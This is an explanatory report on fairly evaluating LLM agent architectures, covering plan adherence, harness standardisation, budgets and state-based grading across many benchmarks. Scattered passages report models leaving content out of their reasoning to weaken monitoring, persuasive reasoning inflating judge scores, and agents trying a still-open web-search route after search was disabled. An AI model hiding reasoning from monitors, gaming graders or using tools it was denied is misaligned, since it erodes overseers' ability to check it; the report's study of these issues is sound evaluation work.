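The study does not report a direct correlation between adherence and success, but its results allow a comparison. For the four routed designs, the researchers measured adherence as the share of planned steps that the agent completed within its budget, which was 24 actions. These are DeepSeek-V4's averages on the 134 ALFWorld tasks:

| Kind of planning | Planned steps per task | Planned steps completed | Plans completed in full | Tasks solved |
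|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 4.1 | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Predefined | 5.9 | 87.1% | 58.7% | 55.6% |
| Hierarchical | 13.1 | 81.2% | 37.1% | 84.0% |
| Search | 3.3 | 99.6% | 98.5% | 91.8% |

The sequential design completed every plan but still failed more than a third of the tasks. It probably achieved perfect adherence because it could revise the plan as it went. The hierarchical design completed few of its long plans in full but solved 84% of the tasks. Search is not directly comparable, because its "steps" are whole alternative plans. A ranking by adherence would put sequential planning first and hierarchical planning last. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 completed 16% of its planned steps with the hierarchical design and 30% with the predefined one, measured on a single seed. The hierarchical design still fixed more bugs, 44.2% against 37.2%.

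The researchers draw a more favourable conclusion about following plans, because the routed designs often did far better than Plan+ReAct. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 solved 48.0% of tasks with Plan+ReAct and 91.8% with search. Extra attempts explain only a little of that gap, since flat ReAct solved 52.6% when the researchers ran it three times and had the same judge pick the best run. But search and hierarchical planning change much more than whether the agent keeps to its plan. The predefined design comes closest to testing that alone, because it only makes the agent work through a fixed list. It raised DeepSeek-V4's success rate from 48.0% to 55.6%, Qwen's from 54.0% to 55.0%, and Gemma's from 15.3% to 51.5%. Making an agent keep to its plan may therefore help some models a lot and others hardly at all.

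Even where the order check is useful, it cannot rank these architectures. The researchers applied it only to Plan+ReAct, because the routed programs start the planned steps in order by design and would pass automatically.

Ratings of plan quality are also a poor guide to whether an agent succeeds. An LLM judge rated each plan from 0 to 3 without seeing how the run went. DeepSeek-V4's plans averaged 2.84 under both Plan+ReAct and sequential planning, although sequential planning solved about 16 percentage points more tasks. Its search plans averaged only 2.53 but had the highest success rate. Across individual ALFWorld tasks, the correlation between a plan's rating and success was never stronger than 0.181.

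### When the grader cannot see the reasoning

A grader can read all of the agent's reasoning text, instead of looking for a plan, to see whether the agent had good grounds for what it did. This is fair only if every agent's reasoning is available in a similar form, and often it isn't. OpenAI, for example, keeps some of its models' reasoning private, and some providers return a summary instead of the full text. A judge that compares a full record with a summary may favour the full record because it explains more, or mark it down because it contains more mistakes to find.

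Agents that show all their reasoning can still differ in style, and style can affect the score. GPA's logical consistency judge gives full marks only if the agent explicitly justifies every action and acknowledges each error before correcting it. An agent that searches the wrong date, notices, and simply searches again can lose marks that it would have kept by acknowledging the mistake first. The judge's instructions also list a plan without a required closing marker as a sample fault. A developer would want to know about the missing marker, but it doesn't affect whether the user got the right answer.

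Recent models also need less written reasoning. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a December report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on its tests of models before release, concludes that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

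In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are, and the test did not involve agents, whose tool calls remain visible however little they write. Still, a grader can no longer assume that an agent guessed just because it gave no explanation. Deducting marks for missing reasoning would penalise some of the most capable models because they can solve problems without writing it out.

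### When the reasoning text misleads the grader

A model generates its reasoning as text, and even when that text is complete, nothing guarantees that it describes the computation that produced an action. An airline agent could write that it had compared fares on both dates after searching only one. The mathematics results show that a model can do a lot of work that never appears in the text. Similarly, in the declared-plans study, agents often didn't do what they had written they would do.

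Models can also control what they write. 凤凰网科技 reports that AISI told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and that recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The result shows that a model can sometimes leave out the part a grader most needs, but not how often this happens in normal use, because these models were told to omit content.

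LLM judges do not reliably check an agent's claims against the tool results. Jia and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study of automatic graders for web agents, which found that LLM judges often overestimate success and miss important details in long, complex traces. Persuasive wording can be enough to make them overestimate success. In *Gaming the Judge*, an agent that succeeded about as often as its counterpart was scored roughly 20 percentage points above its true success rate because of how its reasoning was worded. Brodsky (2026), in *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, reports a similar weakness in safety monitoring, which can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

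A bias of 20 points is more than twice the gap between sequential and predefined planning in the table above. It could change the ranking, because it is unlikely to raise every agent's score equally when some architectures give the judge far more argument to read than others. An evaluator can avoid much of this bias by showing the judge only the results, and can audit the judge before trusting it.

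### Why useful evidence for debugging can make an unfair ranking

Jia and colleagues also object that final outcomes do not show why an agent failed, and their results support this. Together, the GPA judges found 267 of the 281 errors that people had labelled in the Open Deep Research test runs, and located 241 of the errors in the trace. A single general-purpose judge found at most 154. On Snowflake Intelligence, the GPA judges exposed recurring errors caused by flaws in the agent's design, and the developers used these findings to improve the agent.

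Reasoning text can reveal things that aren't visible in a correct answer. In an example from Jia and colleagues, an agent planned to look up a statistic about women in computer science, but its reasoning shows that it recalled the figure from memory and answered without checking. Safety researchers use reasoning text similarly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends monitoring it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but warns that this method misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

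These uses can tolerate gaps in the evidence. A developer can check a suspicious sentence against the tool results, run the agent again, and ignore a false alarm. A stated intention to cheat is important to a safety monitor even if most runs contain none. In a ranking, the same gaps produce score differences between agents that write different amounts, and nobody investigates them. In the declared-plans study, researchers used plan measures to investigate why runs failed, but used each benchmark's own test of success to decide which design worked better.

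Ranking agents by their reasoning text could also make the text less useful for diagnosis. Developers would have a reason to train models to write whatever graders reward, whether or not it reflected how the agent reached its decisions.

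## Fixing the interface, the tools and the budget

Comparing agents of different designs by their outcomes is fair only if they all do the same task under the same conditions. An agent that can search the web, or has an hour instead of five minutes, may do better without being better designed. The evaluator therefore has to decide before the first run what each agent receives, what it may do, how it ends a run and what its budget is.

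### What the interface contract settles

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) introduces EnvTraverse, a framework that fixes only what passes between an agent and its environment. At the start, the environment supplies a text description of the task and sometimes extra files. The agent then sends one action at a time in JSON. After each action, the environment returns files, which may contain text or images, and reports whether the run is over. Thoughts, plans and prompts are not part of these rules, and the agent doesn't need to contain a language model.

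A contract of this kind for the airline task in the earlier sections might read:

- *The agent receives* the customer's message, the airline's policy and descriptions of three tools.
- *It may* call those tools in any order, separately or from inside a program. It may not use the web.
- *It finishes* by calling a "finish" tool with its reply to the customer.
- *It may use* up to 20 database operations, 50 cents and five minutes.

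An agent's permissions need to be tested as well as documented. Rodionov built agents on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with web search switched off and most network traffic blocked. The logs later showed that another route to web search had stayed open and that agents had tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. Rodionov discarded all five batches that contained those runs.

The rule for ending a run can also change an agent's score. If a harness treats any message without a tool call as the final answer, an agent that pauses to report a problem ends its run. In EnvTraverse, only the environment can end a run. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it does so when the agent calls "finish" or runs out of time. The grader checks the result either way, so an agent that did the work but never called "finish" still gets credit.

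Rodionov treats any change to the description, the actions or the form of the observations as a new version of the environment. Leaving the images out of a visual game would create a new version, even though the game had not changed.

### General AgentBench puts every tool in one pool

Most benchmarks give an agent only the tools that suit their own tasks. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, wanted to know what happens when the agent has to find the right tools itself. Their General AgentBench combines 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, covering search, coding, reasoning and tool use. It connects them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models:

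1. Each benchmark's environment runs as an MCP server, a program that offers tools. All the servers start together and wait for requests.
2. A central program, the Host, lists every tool in one registry and records which server provides it.
3. The agent receives the task, one set of instructions shared by all tasks, and the full list of tools. Nothing tells it which kind of task it has.
4. When the agent calls a tool, the Host passes the call to the right server and returns the result in a standard format. Tools that have nothing to do with the task still work.

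Li and colleagues ran ten models both ways, and the larger pool usually lowered their scores and could change their ranking. On the customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, GPT-5 scored 60% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 49% with the benchmark's own tools. With the full pool, GPT-5 fell to 32%, below Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 48%. There were only 50 tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but GPT-5's fall is large.

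Some scores rose, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, which went from 16.2% to 23.1% on BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions. In the run records, agents used tools from other benchmarks to find information. One agent looking for a language model searched the catalogue of Hugging Face, a site that hosts such models, and found details that web searches had missed.

Much of the harm seems to come from agents choosing the wrong tools. About 40% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's calls on the τ²-bench tasks went to tools from other benchmarks. The length of the tool list mattered less, at least for tool-use tasks. Cutting it from 42,000 tokens to 24,000 raised the same model's score only from 34.8% to 35.5%. An evaluator therefore can't treat a few extra tools as harmless, because they may distract some agents and help others.

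### UniACE puts every task in one harness

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, standardised the harness instead. They reduce each benchmark to three parts,

D = ⟨I, T, E⟩,

where I is the set of instructions, T the tools and E the environments, such as files, databases or web pages. For the airline task, I would hold the customer's request and the information needed to grade it, T the three tools, and E the reservation database. A separate configuration specifies the model, the way the agent is organised and the other settings for the run.

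The same general-purpose harness then runs every task in its own copy of the environment, so one run cannot affect the next. Each benchmark keeps its own test of success. Where that test depends on the final state, UniACE replays the benchmark's reference path from the same starting point and compares the resulting state with the agent's. The agent can take a different path, since the reference path is used only to produce the correct end state.

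Zhu and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into this format and compared the new scores with the published ones. Some rose and others fell:

| Tasks | Model | Published score | UniACE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentBench, database | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0% | 55.7% |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2% | 28.7% |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1% | 45.6% |
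| MultiAgentBench, bargaining | Llama-3.1-70B | 72.1% | 38.4% |

On the retail tasks, GPT-4o went from leading GPT-3.5-Turbo by 41 points to trailing it by 27. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote short calls that the harness could run directly, while GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed calls or broke the expected format. On the database tasks, they think GPT-3.5-Turbo gained because it no longer had to write its actions in a text format that the original harness often failed to parse. The comparison uses published scores, so it may also reflect other differences, such as changes to the hosted models, but the 68-point swing on the retail tasks is hard to dismiss.

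Changing the harness can even make a model look less safe. On Agent-SafetyBench, the share of Qwen2.5-72B's interactions graded safe fell from 37.3% to 22.9% in a new harness. Zhu and colleagues think this happened because more of the model's tool calls worked, including harmful ones.

They also tested the environment separately by running search tasks on the live web and on saved pages. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 24.5% live and 59.0% offline on one benchmark, and GPT-4o-mini scored 30.6% and 68.3% on another. Some live pages had disappeared, blocked automated visitors or returned mostly advertising. The gap shows why agents should search the same pages if their scores are to be comparable, but it doesn't measure how unreliable the web is, because the saved collection was probably also easier to search. The team built that collection from the benchmarks' official reference sources.

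### The Evaluation Context Protocol standardises what the grader receives

A third approach leaves both the agent and its tools alone and standardises the report that the agent hands to the grader. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, define three commands that a testing program can send to any agent. The first, "initialize", starts the agent and asks what it can do. "Step" advances it by one turn, and "reset" clears its temporary memory before the next test. After each step the agent returns:

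- *public_output*, the answer the user would see;
- *tool_calls*, the name and arguments of each tool it called;
- *evaluation_context*, an account of why it acted as it did, which need not contain its raw reasoning;
- *logs*, an optional record of the run.

Small adapters translate the output of four popular agent-building frameworks, including LangChain, into this format. An evaluator can then run the same tests on agents built with any of them without rewriting the agents.

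A common format does not make the contents comparable. Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledge that some adapters just join whatever reasoning text the framework exposes, so a score based on evaluation_context would have the problems described in the previous section. The protocol also cannot represent one agent delegating work to another. In its two-agent example, the handoffs appear as ordinary tool calls, so a team would seem to make more tool calls than a single agent doing the same work.

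The protocol's most important omission for comparing architectures is the final state of the environment. The tool_calls field doesn't include the tools' results, and an evaluator would still have to look in the airline's database to see whether the reservation changed. The protocol also has no fields for cost or time. It has working software but no controlled test yet, and Wattamwar and colleagues present it as an early proposal. An evaluator could use it to start agents and collect their answers, and check outcomes and costs independently.

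### How much a harness can add with the same model

Rodionov also used EnvTraverse to measure how much the harness matters when the model and the environment stay fixed. The October 2026 study compared four Codex-based agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover:

- The *baseline* agent had general tools and an instruction to keep working until it had finished.
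- The *stop-and-report* agent differed only in that instruction, which told it to stop and report when it was unsure. No human read the report. A short script reminded the agent of its goal and told it to continue.
- The *scripted-reset* agent added a script that restarted a level after the agent lost.
- The *specialised* agent also organised its records by level and attempt, and had to keep a written description of how the game worked.

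None of them received extra information about the rules of individual games. The score combines the levels completed with how few actions the agent needed, relative to a human reference. Rodionov measured cost in weighted tokens,

C = N_cached / 60 + N_new / 6 + N_output,

where N_cached is input that the model provider had already processed, N_new is other input and N_output is what the model wrote. The weights roughly follow token prices. These are the results for the weakest and strongest model settings:

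| Agent | GPT-5.5, high effort: score | Cost (millions) | GPT-5.6-sol, max effort: score | Cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 27.6% | 9.4 | 89.6% | 15.3 |
| Stop-and-report | 34.9% | 14.2 | 91.0% | 18.0 |
| Scripted reset | 45.9% | 42.2 | 93.3% | 18.9 |
| Specialised | 53.2% | 64.1 | 97.9% | 26.3 |

The specialised harness nearly doubled the score with the weaker setting but added only eight points with the stronger one, partly because little room remained for improvement. The agents could already reset a lost level, but having a script do it closed between 34% and 60% of the gap between the stop-and-report and specialised agents.

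The better harnesses also cost more, so the study doesn't establish whether they would win on an equal budget. Their advantage also didn't carry over to every benchmark. The stop-and-report instruction raised average scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of maze puzzles, by up to 5.2 points, but on Terminal-Bench the differences ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. The instruction helped in all four model settings on ARC-AGI-3, possibly because Rodionov had developed it on that benchmark.

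### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 also led to a public dispute about which harness is fair. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness. That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and cut off the oldest history when it grew too long. OpenAI ran the model with its reasoning retained and older history summarised, and reported that the two changes tripled its scores. OpenAI argued that these settings matched how it trained the model and how customers used it. ARC Prize replied that it used the same standard settings for everyone, without provider-specific features, to keep comparisons fair.

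ARC Prize now reports results for both harnesses described in the first section. In the standard one, a model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in that harness at a cost of $26,000 and 99.9% with its maker's memory features at a cost of $19,000, so higher spending does not explain the better result. With the memory features, the model could reuse its earlier work instead of reconstructing it from notes.

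The lower score measures what the model can do with its own notes, and the higher score measures what it can do with the memory system its maker built for it. ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions" and labels each result accordingly.

### Why no interface or budget is neutral

The dispute illustrates a general objection to standard setups, which is that any interface suits some designs better than others. An interface that accepts one named tool call per turn suits a ReAct loop, but it prevents a code-writing agent from combining many calls in a program, which is that agent's main advantage. In the CodeAct study described earlier, GPT-4 made a large gain by writing code, which a test that allowed only text actions would have missed.

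Limits raise the same problem because designs divide their work differently. On the airline task, the four architectures from the first section might use these amounts:

| Architecture | Calls to the model | Actions in the agents' messages | Database operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct loop | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan first | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Code | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Team | 8 | 6 | 4 |

The plan-first agent's five actions are the lines of its plan, and the team's six include two requests to subagents. With a limit of four model calls, the plan-first and code-writing agents would finish. The ReAct agent would change the booking but fail the task, because it would have no call left to tell the customer about the $38 difference. The team would run out of calls before changing anything. With a limit of four database operations instead, all four agents would finish.

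Counting actions in the environment is therefore fairer than counting turns, and it works for unusual designs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) went to The Duck, an agent that plays by writing and running Python. An evaluator can count its moves in the game the same way as those of an agent that chooses one move at a time. But this count doesn't include the computing an agent does between moves, so it could favour a design that runs a huge search before each move. The evaluator therefore also needs to limit money or time.

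Each of those limits also favours some agents over others. A spending limit favours cheap models, and how much it buys can change whenever a provider changes its prices. A time limit favours teams that work in parallel, and how much an agent gets done within it depends on how busy the provider's servers are. A token limit penalises ReAct loops for rereading their history, although providers often charge much less for text they have already processed. A spending limit is probably the best main limit for a buyer, with a time limit added if the work is urgent. A researcher who wants results that remain comparable after prices change can use fixed token weights, as Rodionov did.

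Even with a fair unit for measuring the budget, evaluators must choose how much to allow. Li and colleagues made agents keep working until their context reached a set size, then compared their scores. On search tasks at 64,000 tokens, DeepSeek-R1 led Qwen3-235B by 20.6% to 5.1%. At 112,000 tokens, Qwen3-235B led by 20.1% to 12.6%. These agents had to use the whole budget and could not stop early, but the reversal shows that testing at only one size can mislead.

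A tight limit can also make an agent look less capable than it is. UniACE set a maximum of 20 steps, and running out of steps accounted for 32.4% of GPT-5-mini's failures. It is unclear what UniACE counts as a step, since its reported averages exceed 20 on some tasks and reach 34.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2 on one part of τ²-bench. An evaluator should define the unit exactly, report how many runs hit the limit, and repeat some tests with a higher limit. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report the budget at which each agent wins.

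### One common harness, or each agent in its best one

One response to these problems is to use the same harness for everyone. In *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend this approach for comparing models, likening it to testing car engines in the same chassis. They argue that without a common harness, a score may depend on details that have little to do with the model. For example, one harness might reject a tool call because of a misplaced comma, while another repairs it and continues. They point out that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large project for testing agents, has already moved several benchmarks onto one harness.

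They also reject using a commercial agent such as Claude Code as the common harness. Its maker has tuned it for its own models, so the test would partly measure how well a rival's model works with another company's product. The same worry applies less strongly to a supposedly neutral harness. A harness that deletes private reasoning will hurt the performance of a model trained to keep it, but may barely affect a model trained to take notes. Testing in one common harness shows only which model works best in that harness. For a more general answer, the evaluator should repeat the test in at least one harness of a different kind.

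The other response is to let every supplier use its best harness. This helps a buyer decide which complete system to use, and it avoids handicapping an unusual design, but it also rewards suppliers for the effort they put into a particular benchmark. Rodionov's specialised agent would be a good choice for playing ARC-AGI-3 games, but its score is little evidence of how it would handle airline bookings. To reduce this problem, the evaluator can keep the test tasks secret, require each supplier to use one harness for several kinds of task, and allow no changes to it once testing starts.

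Neither approach alone shows which architecture is better, because a common harness removes the difference under study and the best-harness approach usually changes the model as well. For the controlled comparison in the first section, where only the harness varies, the interface should accept both single tool calls and programs that call the same tools, and the evaluator should count operations where they reach the environment. Each design also needs a competent implementation. If a team spends a month improving its planner and an afternoon on the ReAct loop it uses for comparison, the planner may win because of the extra work. Giving each design the same practice tasks and the same amount of money for tuning would make that less likely.

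## Checking the result of a tool-using agent

Once every agent has the same task, tools and budget, the evaluator can grade the outcomes. A program can exactly check the changes an agent made to a database. Messages to the user are harder to check because an agent can state the same fact in many ways.

### Five kinds of check

The table lists the main kinds of check, roughly from strictest to loosest. It uses the airline task from the first section, in which the agent should move reservation R17 to flight 214 and tell the customer that the new ticket costs $38 more.

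| Check | What a run needs in order to pass |
|---|---|
| Exact answer | The reply is "$38" and nothing else |
| State comparison | Every field in the database has its expected value |
| Tests on the final state | R17 is on flight 214, and no other reservation has changed |
| Test suite for code | If the job was to repair the airline's software: the tests that used to fail now pass, and the others still pass |
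| LLM judge | A language model reads the request and the result and decides that the agent did the job |

An *exact answer* check costs almost nothing and requires no judgment, but it would reject the reply "The difference is $38". Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, therefore used three versions of it in their benchmark of 812 website tasks:

- *exact_match* requires the reply to be identical to the stored answer. It suits questions such as which customer has cancelled the most orders.
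- *must_include* requires the reply to contain certain text, such as a customer's name and email address.
- *fuzzy_match* has a language model decide whether the reply means the same as the stored answer, so "2h58min" and "2 hours 58 minutes" can both pass.

*WebChoreArena* (2025), a later benchmark of more tedious web tasks, kept all three.

A *state comparison* catches any unwanted change, including those the task's author did not anticipate. *Tests on the final state* take more work to write, but they let the author choose which details matter and allow more than one outcome.

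A *test suite* runs the agent's code, so a correct program can pass no matter how the agent wrote it. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a fix passes only if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking those that already passed. A test suite can find faults only in the behaviour it tests.

An *LLM judge* can assess qualities that are hard to put into code, such as the tone of an apology. But its verdicts on the same output can vary between runs, and the evaluator has to compare them with human verdicts. Anthropic recommends grading with programs where possible and with models where necessary. It also recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks. If the tests require a script to be in a particular folder but the task doesn't name that folder, an agent can write a working script and still fail.

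### Comparing two states step by step

Suppose the airline customer also holds a second reservation, R18, for a trip in June. An agent moves R17 to the right flight but cancels R18 by mistake. A state comparison would find this:

| Field | Start state | Expected end state | Agent's end state | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R17, flight | 102 | 214 | 214 | Correct change |
| R17, fare | $180 | $218 | $218 | Correct change |
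| R17, last updated | 09:00 | 09:04 | 09:11 | Ignore |
| R18, status | Active | Active | Cancelled | Unexpected change |

The run fails because of the last row. A test that looked only at R17 would have passed it.

Write S₀ for the start state, S\* for the expected end state and S₁ for the agent's end state. The evaluator can test directly whether S₁ = S\*, or can compare the changes:

Diff(S₀, S₁) = Diff(S₀, S\*).

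If both comparisons cover every field, they give the same verdict. Listing the changes also shows what went wrong.

Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, built a benchmark around such lists. Its 224 tasks run on replicas of four office services: Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. The grader works as follows:

1. It loads the same starting data for every run and copies all the tables.
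2. After the agent stops, it copies the tables again.
3. It lists every row that the agent added, deleted or modified.
4. It removes changes to fields that the author marked as irrelevant, such as the time of the last update.
5. It checks the rest against the task's assertions. Each assertion describes a kind of change and how many rows should show it.
6. If any change remains that no assertion explains, the run scores zero.

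For a task with m assertions,

pass = clean × a₁ × a₂ × … × aₘ,

where *clean* is 1 if there are no unexplained changes and each *a* is 1 if its assertion holds.

In one Box task, the agent has to find two copies of a text about Argentina's economic crisis, delete the misfiled one, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The grader checks that one file with "crisis" in its name was deleted from the root folder and that another such file was updated with the new tag. An agent that added the tag without opening the file would also pass, because reading a file changes nothing.

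Pysklo and colleagues also report a partial-credit score, which adds up the assertions that hold in clean runs, so a task with ten assertions counts ten times as much as a task with one. When agents had no documentation for the services, Grok-4.1-Fast scored slightly higher on this measure than Gemini-3-Flash, 74.9 to 73.8. But Gemini-3-Flash fully completed 67% of tasks and Grok-4.1-Fast only 52%, so someone who needs finished tasks would prefer Gemini-3-Flash.

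Pysklo and colleagues say that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses changes to unrelated records. This conflicts with Yao and colleagues' description of a full-database comparison, which would also catch the cancellation of R18.

State comparison doesn't depend on how the agent communicates with the customer. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) introduces UI-TAU Bench, in which the agent writes the code for a form and the customer fills it in instead of chatting. The benchmark still grades the run by whether the resulting database exactly matches the expected one.

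### Fields to ignore and tasks with several good outcomes

Some fields of the state differ between two equally good runs. *CAREFUL-BENCH* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026), which extends an existing tool-calling benchmark, had to leave four such fields out of its comparisons, including the simulated services' random-number generators, a clock reading, and a price quote that the travel service saves when an agent looks up a fare. Because even a lookup can change the state, an agent could fail for checking one extra price if the grader compared the saved quote.

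Ignoring too much is also risky. If the author excludes a reservation's notes because agents word them differently, the grader will miss a false note. For other differences, the author has to decide what the customer needs. An agent might cancel R17 and book flight 214 under a new reservation number. The customer would have the right flight, but an exact comparison would fail the run.

Many real requests have several good outcomes. If flights on 13 and 14 May both cost $218, the customer might be happy with either. The author can deal with this in three ways:

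- *Narrow the request.* The customer could ask for the earlier flight if the fares are equal, leaving one correct end state.
- *List the acceptable end states.* A run passes if its end state matches any of them.
- *Write a condition.* R17 must be on a direct flight on one of the two dates, and no other such flight may be cheaper.

τ-bench narrows its requests. Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction for the simulated customer, ran an agent on it, looked for ambiguities and revised the wording. They then ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and reviewed every task with little or no success. Leaving out the preferred payment method, for example, could have let the customer choose a different card in each run. This takes a lot of work before testing, but makes grading fast and objective.

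Checking a condition is more practical when many outcomes are acceptable, and it lets the benchmark keep open-ended requests. The condition can still exclude a good solution that nobody anticipated. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in τ²-bench after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result.

### AppWorld's tests on the final state

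*ProST* (2025) describes AppWorld as a simulation of nine everyday apps, including Gmail, Amazon and the payment service Venmo. Its database holds about 370,000 rows for around 100 invented people. Agents use the apps by writing code that calls 457 APIs. For each of the 750 tasks, people wrote several assertions that must hold in the final database.

Suppose the task is to repay a friend $20. The assertions could require exactly one new payment, for $20, to that friend, while allowing any wording in the payment note. They could also require that the agent sent no other money and deleted no messages. Kovalenko and Redchych note that AppWorld's tests catch unintended changes of this kind.

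The tasks come from 250 scenarios, with an average of three tasks each. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's page *AppWorld Normal* reports the share of tasks that each agent completes and the share of scenarios in which it passes every test on every task. An agent that solves two out of three tasks in every scenario would score 67% on tasks and 0% on scenarios.

### Inspecting websites and whole computers

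When a task changes a website, WebArena's grader runs a short program. A *locator* finds the relevant content by querying a database, calling the site's API or reading part of a page, and the program then checks that content for required text.

One task is to ask "whether I need a car in NYC" on a discussion site. The locator finds the newest post, and the grader checks that the post's address contains "/f/nyc" and its text contains "a car in NYC". The grader would therefore accept a post that said "Never rent a car in NYC" and reject one that asked "Do I need to drive in New York?"

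Some WebArena checks depend on the interface the agent uses. When the user asks to see the merge requests (proposed code changes) assigned to them, the grader checks the address of the page open at the end. That is reasonable for agents that work through a browser, but an agent that retrieved the list with a program could give the user the same information and fail because its browser would still be on another page.

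Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OSWorld*, extended this kind of grading to a whole computer. Each of their 369 main tasks follows the same sequence:

1. The system starts a virtual machine, a simulated computer, from a saved snapshot.
2. It downloads the task's files, opens programs and arranges the windows, so that the agent starts partway through someone's work.
3. The agent uses the mouse and keyboard.
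4. After the agent stops, the system prepares the result for inspection, for example by saving a file or reopening a program.
5. Small programs called *getters* collect the evidence, such as a spreadsheet or the browser's cookies.
6. An evaluation function checks the evidence and returns a score between 0 and 1.

If the user wanted to delete Amazon's cookies, the getter reads the browser's cookie data and the function checks that none from Amazon remain. If the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, a getter can fetch the current value from the web during grading.

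The preparation step can affect what counts as success. If the system saves an open document before inspecting it, an agent that did not save can still pass. A test of saving has to leave that step out.

These scripts take a lot of work. *OSWorld* needed 134 different evaluation functions, and nine of its authors annotated the tasks. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark from November, still takes this approach and covers Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS and Android, with a different reset method for each.

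WebArena and OSWorld also include impossible tasks, which an agent passes by recognising that they are impossible. These tasks discourage invented answers but also reward giving up. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-4 to stop if a task seemed impossible, it recognised 78% of the impossible tasks but wrongly gave up on 55% of the possible ones. Without that instruction, it recognised 44% of the impossible tasks, but its overall success rate rose from 11.7% to 14.4%. Evaluators should therefore report results for possible and impossible tasks separately.

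### ThinkingBox's controlled environments

Grading the final state is fair only if the agent's run alone produced it. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* sets out four requirements for this:

- The starting records and the expected result are known.
- The agent can change records only through the tools it has been given.
- A simulated user answers the agent's questions.
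- Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the environment.

In Microsoft's example, a guest asks for a quiet hotel room. At the start, the booking has no special requests and the support ticket is open. At the end, the booking must contain the request, and the ticket must be solved with the right explanation.

Microsoft shows two ways to test this. One compares a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the database, with the hash of the expected database. The other checks three fields in the booking and the ticket. If an agent also changed another guest's booking, the hash comparison would normally catch it, but the three-field check would not. The hash comparison could also reject a harmless difference in the wording of the room request, unless the system standardises the text first.

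The agent must also tell the guest that a quiet room is subject to availability. Because the wording can vary, an LLM judge checks the reply for this with one yes-or-no question. The judge does not decide whether the booking is correct, so a persuasive reply cannot make up for a missing update.

For each attempt, ThinkingBox starts new copies of the servers that provide the tools and loads the initial records. When the conversation ends, it collects the final records through a tool that the agent cannot see, runs the tests and shuts the servers down.

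ThinkingBox-Bench, the accompanying benchmark, has 507 business tasks. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on every task, and the best, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65.4% of attempts. According to the traces, an average of 77.5% of failed runs went wrong mainly because the agent did not recover from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. Another 12.1% made a wrong change, 2.5% never attempted the required change, and 7.9% failed mainly because of the reply.

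### How BFCL moved from calls to states

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) has gradually shifted from grading function calls to grading their results. Patil, Mao and Yan, in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, describe it as the de facto standard for evaluating function calling. Kovalenko and Redchych divide its checks into three generations.

The original grader checked syntax by turning the model's call into a tree containing the function's name and arguments, then comparing it with a reference call. It ignored differences in spacing but not in the choice of function. This check is fast and needs no working service, but it cannot show whether a different call would have worked.

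The next grader executed the call. EvalScope's *bfcl v3*, the documentation for a testing tool, gives the example of checking whether a file operation succeeds. This catches calls that look right but don't work, though it can miss calls that run without errors and do the wrong thing.

BFCL's third version added multi-turn conversations in which a model may need to make many tool calls. After each turn, the grader compares the state of the simulated services with the state the reference calls produce, so the model can use a different sequence of calls.

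The older checks are still useful. In a joint announcement, Salesforce and Berkeley call the syntax check the gold standard for calls that a model makes without worked examples. A request that needs only one call has fewer valid alternatives that the check could wrongly reject.

### What BFCL's current checker accepts

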